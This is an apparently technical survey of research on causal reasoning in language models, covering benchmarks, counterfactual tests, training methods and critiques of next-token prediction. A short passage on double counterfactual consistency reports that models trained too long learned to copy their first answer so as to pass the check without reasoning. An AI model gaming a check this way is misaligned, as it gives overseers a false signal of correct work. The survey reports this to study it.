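Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to do experiments just by reading about other people's. They distinguish passive data, which the learner had no part in producing, from observational data, which is collected without intervening. The results in a scientific paper are passive data for its reader, but they still come from interventions.

The theoretical argument divides the task into two parts. Suppose the training data show an expert who first sets each variable in turn to see what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal. A system that has learned to imitate the experimenting part can apply it to an unfamiliar problem. The hierarchy theorem is then not an obstacle, because the system has collected the interventional data it needs.

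One experiment tested this with a small network trained to imitate an expert on problems with five variables, A to E. The causal links changed from problem to problem, but in the training data D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test problems, the strongest influence on E ran through D. When told to maximise E, the network experimented, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best policy than to any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. The network had to intervene on the variables during the test, as watching them was not enough.

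The language model in the study was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word. The researchers described a game in which each object has a colour, a shape and a texture. Picking an object that is unique in one of these properties earns a reward, but the player isn't told which property it is. The model could first change objects and see which ones earned a reward, and then had to choose one in a final round. Its prompt contained four worked games in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two, while in the test it was the third.

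Chinchilla succeeded on the third property only when the worked games included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected worked games that gave good results on the two familiar properties, and the model chose its actions from a list instead of devising them. The result shows that a pure text predictor can apply a strategy of experimentation to a new case with considerable help, but not that it would propose the right experiment unprompted.

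Explanations can also resolve questions that observations leave open. In another test, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the data could not show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when each property singled out a different object, and explanations about the other properties had the corresponding effect. Human writing is full of such explanations, which is a good reason to doubt that the treatment table fairly represents what language models learn from.

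Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as acting and seeing the results. The causal systems they studied were small, with few possible experiments, and it is an open question whether the approach works on more realistic ones.

### Counterfactuals worked out from examples

In June 2025, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether networks could answer counterfactual questions about a system they knew only from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained pairs of numbers that followed the rule

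$$y = \beta x + u,$$

where $\beta$ was the same throughout the prompt and the background term $u$ differed from pair to pair. The prompt then pointed to one pair and asked what its $y$ would have been with a different $x$.

Suppose the examples suggest that $\beta = 2$, and the pair in question is $x = 3$, $y = 7$. Its background term must then be $7 - 2 \times 3 = 1$. If $x$ had been 5, $y$ would have been $2 \times 5 + 1 = 11$. A network that ignored the background term would wrongly answer 10, which is the best guess for a new pair with $x = 5$ if the background terms average zero.

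All four kinds of network in the study learned to do this for new values of $\beta$. The transformer, the design behind most language models, was the most accurate and needed the fewest examples. Without attention, the transformer's error stayed as high as if it had ignored the examples. Spreading a fixed total of eight attention heads over more layers reduced the error, presumably because the network has to find the right pair before it can calculate with that pair. More varied training data also helped, including on test data from a different distribution.

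These experiments show that the architecture can carry out the steps of counterfactual reasoning, but not that ordinary pretraining teaches them. The researchers trained the networks on correct counterfactual answers, which rarely appear in a corpus. They also chose problems in which the observed values determine the background term exactly. Miller and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a network that has learned the rule can calculate the counterfactual from the observed values alone. The condition fails for the untreated patient because the outcome shows only that $U_R$ was above 0.3, and the patient's chance of being saved could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

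### What robust decisions require

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions after a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

In this setting, an agent sees some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Someone then changes the environment by intervening on its variables, for example by forcing one to a fixed value or choosing at random between several such interventions. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. If its decisions are the best possible after every such change, then in almost all environments those decisions alone are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff.

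The proof relies on finding where the best decision switches. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will recover and earns a point for being right. If everyone gets the treatment, it should bet on recovery, which has a 70% chance. Now suppose someone also prevents recovery with probability $q$. The chance of recovery becomes $0.7(1-q)$, which falls below one half when $q$ exceeds about 0.29. An observer who sees the agent change its bet at that value can calculate the 70%. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the rest of the causal model.

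The theorem also covers agents whose decisions are slightly worse than the best, though the recovered model is then slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after these changes.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. A doctor or medical AI that can assess these patients well without a period of trial and error must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

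The theorem supports the critics as much as their opponents, because it applies only to robust agents and doesn't show that any language model is robust. A robust agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, which is a very demanding standard. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, which excludes most tasks that AI agents perform, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as one, and the network need not store anything that looks like a causal graph. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, so for text predictors the question is still how much the corpus determines.

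### Accurate prediction without the law

A model may predict its training data well without learning the law that generated them, even when that law is simple. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be an exact match).

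The researchers then trained this model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from its path, so they supplied two true force values from each test orbit. They then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions in five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, none of them close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the right law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

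Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that next-token prediction can teach a model to pick legal moves without teaching it the exact board. The trained models' top predictions were legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when researchers trained one of the models to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. To predict the next legal move, a model only has to distinguish boards that allow different moves.

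The Othello models did learn something about the board, however. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at identifying which player had more pieces. Richens and Everitt cite an earlier study in which researchers edited a network's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match. A network can apparently represent the state of a game without consistently using that representation in new tasks.

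Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, the model represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and even after training it had only a rough map of space. Liu's team instead used plain numbers and added noise to the training inputs, so that the model learned to tolerate its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the model could use, and measured how accurately they could read the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit from the model's internal states.

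| Past positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given only two positions, the model had to work out the planet's acceleration, as in Newtonian mechanics. When given 100, it could fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. The version with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately but represented force less well. This is the most troubling result for anyone who hopes that a lower prediction loss will lead a model to the causal law.

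The difference should matter when someone intervenes. If a rocket pushed a planet onto a new path, the old ellipse would no longer predict its position, but the law of gravity would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would handle such cases better, but they didn't test this.

Results from models trained on planetary positions alone don't transfer directly to language models, which also learn from physics textbooks that explain gravity. A language model may still fail to apply the law even if it knows it. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in mid-2025, the positions of a planet and ten true force values, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models had to recognise that the problem was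 about gravity before they could apply the law.

### When a model treats its own words as evidence

A language model in use also acts, because it writes some of the text it bases its later predictions on. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that this creates a causal error even for a perfect predictor. In their example, a customer asks an imagined fast-food assistant what is on the menu, and it says cheeseburgers. The assistant accepts the customer's correction to tacos, but says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

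Suppose a restaurant serves cheeseburgers on half of all days and tacos on the other half. A model learns from transcripts in which the staff could see the menu and named the right dish 90% of the time. The model can't see the menu, so when a customer asks what is on it, the model imitates the staff and says "cheeseburgers" in half of all conversations. In the transcripts, that reply was good evidence because the staff had seen the menu. If the model treats its own reply as equally good evidence, it becomes 90% sure of cheeseburgers, even though it picked the reply at random and the probability is still 50%.

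The customer, who can see a sign, now says that it's tacos. Suppose customers are right about this 80% of the time. The model should think that cheeseburgers have only a 20% chance. But if it counts its own reply as evidence, it puts the chance at

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

and sticks to its guess. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. It may contribute to the behaviour that Laban and colleagues saw in long conversations, where models relied on their own premature answers, though that study didn't test the explanation.

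The correction is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions. Let $d$ be the dish on the menu, $w$ the model's own words and $c$ the customer's reply. If the model counts its words as evidence, it updates by

$$P(d \mid w, c) \propto P(w \mid d)\,P(c \mid d, w)\,P(d).$$

If it treats them as an intervention, it updates by

$$P(d \mid \mathrm{do}(w), c) \propto P(c \mid d, w)\,P(d).$$

The formula with "do" leaves out $P(w \mid d)$, the evidence the statement would have provided if someone who knew had made it. The customer's reply still counts in full as evidence, so a model can learn from the consequences of what it says but gains no evidence from having said it.

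More training on the same transcripts doesn't help, because the formula without "do" is the right one for predicting what staff and customers will say next, and so gives the lowest log loss. The two formulas agree when the model has access to whatever information the staff had, so putting the menu in the prompt solves the problem in this case. Otherwise, choosing between them requires knowing what causes what. For example, if the speaker were a chef who decides the menu by announcing it, the statement would determine what was on it.

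Ortega and colleagues propose training models to distinguish evidence from their own interventions. Error signals based on what an expert actually did teach a model to treat text as evidence, while counterfactual signals, based on what the expert would have done in the model's place, teach it to treat its own actions as interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this requires an expert who is available during training, which recorded text doesn't provide.

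## Training models to reason about interventions and counterfactuals

Nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under a treatment they never had, so real data do not contain the answers to counterfactual questions. Researchers therefore train causal reasoning on small artificial systems, such as computer programs, in which they can change one thing and rerun the system. A model that improves on these problems may only have become better at calculating from a causal description it was given. The claims that it also judges causes better in ordinary questions, or that it has learned a causal model of some part of the world, are stronger and need different evidence.

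### Benchmarks and shortcuts

Much of this research starts from two benchmarks that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, Corr2Cause and CLadder. In Corr2Cause, a model reads which variables are correlated and decides whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and C are each correlated with B but not with each other. If there are no hidden causes, A and C must both cause B, so the claim "A causes B" is valid. Suppose instead that A and C are also correlated, but not among cases with the same value of B. Then A might affect C through B, C might affect A through B, or B might cause both. The claim is now invalid because A causes B in only one of these three possibilities.

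Early models did badly on the benchmark. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports an F1 score of 29% for GPT-4, compared with 20% for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of a model's "valid" verdicts that are right with the share of valid claims it identifies.) RoBERTa, a much smaller model, reached 95% after training on the benchmark but fell to 55% when the questions were paraphrased. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. With a prompt that described a standard algorithm for finding causes, the models scored 66% and 65% respectively. Splitting the algorithm into four prompts raised the scores to 84% and 80%. Both models could follow a causal method quite well, but the researchers had chosen the method.

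CLadder consists of yes-or-no questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A program generates each question by describing a causal graph, listing some probabilities and asking, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. The program can always generate new questions, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that current reasoning models regularly scored above 90%.

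Clarke's team also found ways to get high scores without causal reasoning. A model can correctly answer nearly all of CLadder's questions about the effect of an action by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". The same rule would make a helpful treatment look harmful if doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, got 87% across all question types from surface features of the text. Four open language models that started at 52–64% all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples.

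This doesn't prove that leading models use the same shortcuts, because the random forest was trained on CLadder questions and outsiders can't tell whether the leading models were. But when Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the causal graph, which a formal solution requires, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models may have guessed the missing graph from the rest of the question, so this test isn't decisive. The results on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with a similar design and wording, are more damaging because models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance. A high CLadder score is therefore weak evidence even of correct calculation.

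### Inferring what was hidden

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, use short programs to test counterfactual reasoning. In a simple program of this kind, `x` is visible and `r` is a hidden whole number from 0 to 10:

```
def f(x, r):
    if r > 5:
        return x + r
    return x * r
```

Suppose someone runs the program with `x = 3` and gets 12. What would it have returned with `x = 5`?

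To find the answer, we first infer the hidden number `r`, which must be 9 (because 3 + 9 = 12) or 4 (because 3 × 4 = 12). We then change `x` to 5 and leave `r` as it was. Finally, we recompute and get 14 if `r` was 9, or 20 if it was 4. Both answers are valid because the observation doesn't show which value `r` had.

If the question reveals that `r` was 9, the model has nothing to infer, and the question becomes interventional. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many earlier tests of "counterfactual" reasoning were of this easier kind. In one of them, models had to add 27 and 62 in base 9 instead of base 10, which changes a rule but leaves no hidden value to infer.

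The researchers compared models' accuracy on the same programs with some values hidden and with those values shown. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both strong models in 2025, accuracy was 25–40% lower when the values were hidden. Difficulty also varied with the type of program, and o4-mini gave exactly the right set of answers for 90% of long programs with nested conditions but only 42% of programs with several hidden numbers.

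Word problems showed a similar gap. In one, lunch trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unknown service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, so the fee must be 50 cents, and eleven trays would cost $648.78. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when the text stated the equivalent of the fee and 68.6% when the model had to infer it.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on short programs that contained only if-else conditions. Some models learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. Others were trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only for giving the exact set of valid answers. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter versions gave that set.

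| Test programs | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conditions, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer, nested conditions | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

The researchers' figures support a milder version of their conclusion that imitation hurts performance out of distribution while reinforcement learning generalises. Imitation helped with longer programs and with several hidden numbers, though less than reinforcement learning did. It lowered accuracy on while loops and did not improve the models on word problems, where reinforcement learning helped at every size. The smallest model was an exception on familiar programs, scoring 44.4% after imitation and 20.2% after reinforcement learning.

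Accuracy could be low even when a model generalised. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model still failed on more than 90% of the while loops, whereas the model whose reasoning the others had imitated solved 63.1%.

To find out what had changed, the researchers had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning. Larger untrained Qwen models calculated more accurately but were no better at planning the three steps. Reinforcement learning produced the best plans, and most of the remaining errors on the harder programs were in the arithmetic or in following the code. But the grading was somewhat unfair to the other models because it gave the lowest planning score to solutions that began by trying every possible hidden value, which is a good way to infer `r` when there are only eleven possibilities.

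Whether reinforcement learning outperforms supervised training depends on the model's size and the type of question. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave Qwen2.5 models complete descriptions of random systems with ten variables and asked them to calculate probabilities. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did better than supervised training on observational and interventional questions, and also when the test questions came from a different level of the causal hierarchy than the training questions. It did worse at 3 billion parameters, and at every size when both training and test questions were counterfactual.

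The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward right answers that a model already produces occasionally. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model tried to work through the probabilities but rarely succeeded, and after training it guessed instead. In larger models, the training reduced specific mistakes, such as treating an intervention as an observation.

The main comparison also favours reinforcement learning because the supervised models had to answer without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, an untrained model that reasoned before answering did better than a trained one that answered directly. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training objective.

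### Training on causal formulas

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) compared five training methods on the same seven kinds of causal calculation, including the average effect of a treatment, its effect on the people who received it, and the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without it. The 3,500 training questions were about randomly generated systems of ten variables. Some variables had realistic names and relationships, some had real names but random relationships, and some had meaningless four-letter strings as names.

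The table shows the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, already briefly trained by imitation, after further training with each method. KTO resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO) but uses responses labelled good or bad one at a time, and PPO resembles GRPO but trains a critic. The first results column covers CaLM, an existing benchmark. The questions in the next column require correcting for a confounder, and those in the last lack information needed for an answer.

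| Further training | CaLM | Confounded | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 39.2% | 51.9% |
| Imitation | 70.2% | 53.9% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 52.4% | 39.0% | 55.3% |
| KTO | 57.4% | 38.2% | 56.6% |
| PPO | 92.1% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| GRPO | 93.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

PPO and GRPO had by far the highest scores on every test. The questions normally name the quantity to calculate. When the researchers left this out, average accuracy fell by 3.2 points for PPO and GRPO but by 30.7 points for imitation. The training barely changed scores on three mathematics tests.

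The paper's headline comparison is less convincing. OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4% on CaLM, well below the small model's 93.5%, but the researchers had built their training questions by copying CaLM's method, so the small model had learned the expected format and conventions while o3 had not. The much larger Qwen3 235B scored exactly zero on four of the seven tasks, which suggests a problem with format or conventions more than a total inability to calculate.

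One worked example in the paper appears to have the wrong answer. It describes an invented world in which "appearance" is high with probability 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low, and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. It would have been much less likely, but the answer key has "yes" because it subtracts the probabilities in the opposite order. If the test uses the same order, correct reasoning can be marked wrong. On questions of this type, o3 scored 30% and the GRPO model 90%. The gap was much smaller on average treatment effects, where o3 scored 84% and the GRPO model 99%.

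The comparison among the five methods doesn't have this problem, since all of them used the same questions. But imitation, DPO and KTO used responses that DeepSeek-R1 had written, while PPO and GRPO used the model's own attempts, and this difference may matter as much as the choice of objective.

### Building simulators one variable at a time

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) provides some evidence for this, because it used ordinary imitation training with the model's own correct solutions as the examples. At each stage, the model attempted a set of questions, a program checked the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those it got right before moving on to larger systems.

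The questions came from simulators, which are structural causal models written as Python programs. A language model builds each simulator one variable at a time, and a checker confirms after every step that the program runs and that no variable causes itself. Building in steps is much more reliable than writing a large simulator all at once. Half of GPT-5's attempts to write a connected system of 20 variables in a single step failed.

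Qwen2.5 3B was trained on simulators with made-up variable names, starting with two variables and working up to eight, and then tested on systems with up to ten. To get credit, the model usually had to predict every variable the simulator computed, not only the one of interest.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Code with made-up names | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Code about medicine | 18.3% | 31.1% |
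| Medical systems described in words | 12% | 31% |
| School word problems with some rules unstated | 13.8% | 19.4% |
| Asia, an existing network about lung disease | 4.0% | 15.5% |

GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% on the code with made-up names and 60.9% on the medical code. The small model scored nearly as well on the kind of problem it had been trained on, but much worse on the medical code.

Training on code transferred surprisingly well to text. On the medical systems described in words, a model trained on code averaged 31%, compared with only 19% for one trained on made-up systems described in words. Training on code and then on words gave 34%. Unlike real medical writing, however, these descriptions state every rule explicitly, such as which vaccination history leads to which immune status, so the model never has to work out the causal structure. The improvement was under six percentage points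 on the school word problems, which are closer to ordinary text.

The training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. On the Asia network, accuracy on a single attempt nearly quadrupled, but the share of questions the model got right at least once in several attempts rose only from 22% to 23.5%. Astorga and colleagues also warn that better performance on new systems doesn't guarantee that a model has learned mechanisms that hold everywhere.

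The choice of simulators mattered too. Models trained on systems generated by a simple program, in which every variable followed the same logical rule, improved much less on the outside tests. Simulators that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for its own training worked about as well as ones from GPT-5, at least on systems with made-up names.

### Changing a question and changing it back

All these methods need a program that can supply the right answer. Lin and colleagues propose double counterfactual consistency, a check that doesn't need one. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's premises and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The check compares the first answer with the third.

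For example, a model works out that three pens at $2 each cost $6. It then supposes that each pen costs $5 and gets $15. Finally, it restores the price to $2, and the answer should return to $6. With $\hat{Y}$ for the answer to the original question and $\hat{Y}'$ for the answer after the change and its reversal, the score is

$$\text{DCC} = \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{Y} = \hat{Y}'\big].$$

A model can fail by making the change wrongly, not undoing it properly, or miscalculating. In one failed response, Microsoft's Phi-4 made its error when undoing the change.

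The researchers use the score to compare models, select answers and train models. To select an answer, the model tries again until its first and last answers match, which took about four attempts on average. For training, the score replaces the usual check for correctness as the reward in reinforcement learning. Selection and training both improved most models on school mathematics problems with an added "if" condition. Only the Llama models improved on altered programming questions, and both methods brought little or no gain over giving the model worked examples on the original mathematics problems. The study did not compare selection with a majority vote over the same number of attempts, so some of the benefit may come from trying more than once.

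A model can pass this test without understanding causes. The middle answer isn't scored, so a model that says the pens would cost $100 at the higher price still passes if it says $6 before and after. It can also copy its first answer, because all three steps are normally in the same response. Lin and colleagues saw this shortcut emerge when they trained for too long, and they recommend stopping early. They also suggest running the steps separately, with each one receiving only the previous answer. That prevents direct copying, but a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to the original question still passes.

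The test also has no hidden condition to infer, so by Vashishtha and colleagues' standard, it checks whether a model can carry out and undo an intervention, not whether it can answer a full counterfactual question.

### From calculation to judgement

In most of these studies, the question supplies the causal structure. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) makes this point about CLadder, which includes the graph and the numbers in each question and so measures how accurately a model calculates. Ordinary questions usually leave the causal structure out. If a hospital manager reports that treated patients recover less often and asks whether to stop the treatment, a good answer depends on asking which patients received it, since the manager may not have mentioned how sick they were.

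The questions with missing information in Chen and colleagues' study come closest to this, and the GRPO model handled 86.5% of them. But the prompt told the model what to say if a condition was missing. A model that can spot missing conditions with that instruction may still take the manager's figures at face value without it.

Results are less consistent on tests in which models work with data or act in an environment. On *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1%. The Gemini model had 78.7% and Claude Fable 68.6%, though the margins of error were wide. On *CausalGame* (2026), which tests agents in games, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 and GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 58.4. The much smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 58.3, so more capable models are not always better at this kind of task. These scores can't show whether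 any particular causal training helped, because they compare finished products that differ in many ways.

There is even less evidence that this training gives a language model a causal model of the world. Using systems with made-up names prevents the language model from answering from memory, but it also means the training teaches nothing about how real drugs or economies work. At most, the language model learns a general method that it could apply to causal knowledge from elsewhere. Showing that it had a causal model of medicine would require testing its decisions after many kinds of change to a medical setting, including changes that no question described in advance.

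Most of these methods also leave the training objective unchanged. Imitation uses cross-entropy, and reinforcement learning usually rewards only a correct final answer and the right format. The training is causal because of the choice of questions and the program that checks the answers. A model gets the same reward whether it inferred the hidden condition or found a pattern in how the questions were written, so the training is limited by how well the questions rule out such shortcuts.

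## Changing the pretraining loss itself

Most training for causal reasoning changes the questions a model is trained on and leaves the loss alone. Some critics think this can't be enough, because the problem is next-token prediction itself. Their best-known argument is that small errors add up as a model writes. A less familiar one is that pretraining always supplies the correct text so far, which can keep a model from learning to plan.

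### Compounding errors

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that models that generate one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

At $e = 0.001$, a 1,000-token answer is error-free about 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun says this can't be fixed without a major redesign, and repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

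The algebra in the error-compounding argument is right, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no way to recover from them.

Whether errors are independent strongly affects how many answers contain one. Suppose a model makes 0.01 errors per token in one answer out of ten, perhaps because it knows little about the subject, and none in the other nine. The average rate is still 0.001, but 90% of its 1,000-token answers are now free of errors. One reason to expect related errors, according to *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), is that attention processes every token with the same fixed matrices.

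*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. Concentration alone doesn't make a long answer more likely to be free of errors. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key and account for all the errors, an average error rate of 0.001 means a rate of 0.011 for the key tokens, and the answer is free of errors 37% of the time, the same as if the errors were spread evenly. The improvement depends on a further assumption, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The researchers haven't measured this, and they also describe the share of key tokens as stable, which would make their number grow in proportion to length.

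One error can also make later errors more likely, so that long answers are worse than LeCun's formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, they named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3 32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, half would have lasted 69 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and larger models were no less affected. But versions of Qwen3 trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so in this case later training fixed the problem without a change to the pretraining loss.

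Recovery changes the result even more. Suppose an answer goes wrong with probability $e = 0.001$ at each token, and a wrong answer gets back on track with probability $r = 0.01$. The probability that it is on track after $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-e-r)^n,$$

which is 91% at 1,000 tokens. This is the chance that the answer ends up right, not that it never contained a mistake, so it suits a calculation better than a list of facts. Miranda proposes fitting a model of this kind to real success rates, but reports no results.

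Models can recover from errors, but often don't. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by AI agents using websites and office software, and found that the agents resolved 725 of them without help. The share ranged from 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks to 66% for the best model on desktop tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models corrected an error planted in their written reasoning in 27% of continuations. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was.

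LeCun's formula therefore poorly describes models that can check and revise their work. It is also not really an argument against the training loss, because it would apply to any system that writes one token at a time, regardless of how it was trained.

### A first step that training doesn't teach

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a path-finding puzzle to describe a fault that lies in training. From a start point S, one path runs through A and B to C, and another through D and E to F. The prompt lists the links between points in random order and names F as the goal, so the right answer is S, D, E, F.

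In training, the model predicts each step from the true steps before it. When it predicts E, the text already contains D, so the model only has to find the link that starts at D. It can find F from E in the same way. Only D is hard to predict, because two links leave S. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, from F to E to D.

A network soon learns to copy its way along a path, and the later steps then provide no more training signal. The remaining signal is the loss on the first step, which falls only if the network gets the whole backward trace right, because a mistake anywhere in the trace makes the first step arbitrary. If the trace takes $l$ operations and the network has $c$ candidates for each, it may have to search $c^l$ combinations.

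Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 puzzles. The models fit the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random. When given a random first step, they followed that path to its end almost every time on most graphs, whether or not it led to the goal.

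Step-by-step generation can express the right solution, since by the chain rule some next-token predictor gives D a probability of 1. Its loss is lower by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per puzzle, than that of a predictor that guesses between A and D. The right solution therefore has the lowest cross-entropy loss, but training fails to find it. The same kinds of network learned the task when the researchers had them write the path backwards, which needs only one lookup per step. Compounding errors do not explain the failure, since the model goes wrong at the first step.

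The example also shows that a model can be calibrated without being able to plan. A model that gave A and D a probability of 0.5 each would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the path.

Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true steps in the model's input with a dummy symbol, so it had nothing to copy from. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually made the task too hard for the model to fit even the training puzzles. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise describes the method as inconsistent, but counts its partial success as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

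How much this matters for ordinary text is unclear. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels learns to write endings that fit the backstory, but not to plan a backstory that will resolve a later conflict. They didn't test this. A model that reasons before answering can also avoid the problem by writing out the backward trace first.

### Predicting several tokens, or their order

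Multi-token prediction, one of five families of alternatives in the survey by Wyatt and colleagues, makes copying harder during pretraining. At each position, the model predicts the next $N$ tokens from the text so far:

$$L_{\text{MTP}} = -\sum_t \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q(x_{t+n} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

In the puzzle, a model at S now has to predict D, E and F before seeing any of them. Extra layers predict the later tokens, and developers can drop these layers after training or use them to speed up generation. DeepSeek-V3 used a variant in which the extra layers also receive the true tokens that come before the one they predict.

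Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) argue in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* that predicting distant tokens exactly is too difficult to be a good training signal. Their method, token order prediction, trains the model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. A token whose next appearance is $d$ places away gets a score of $W - d$, where $W$ is the length of the window, and tokens that don't appear in the window get no score.

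Take "the cat sat on the mat" with a window of four. After the first "the", the scores are 3 for "cat", 2 for "sat", 1 for "on" and 0 for the second "the". A softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one, gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $y_t$ for the scores and $s_t$ for the model's own scores, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{TOP}} = -\sum_t \sum_v \text{softmax}(y_t)_v\, \log \text{softmax}(s_t)_v,$$

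where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the usual one. The 0.64 for "cat" is a measure of nearness and not the probability of anything, so the model needs a separate output for next-token probabilities, and developers discard the ranking output after training.

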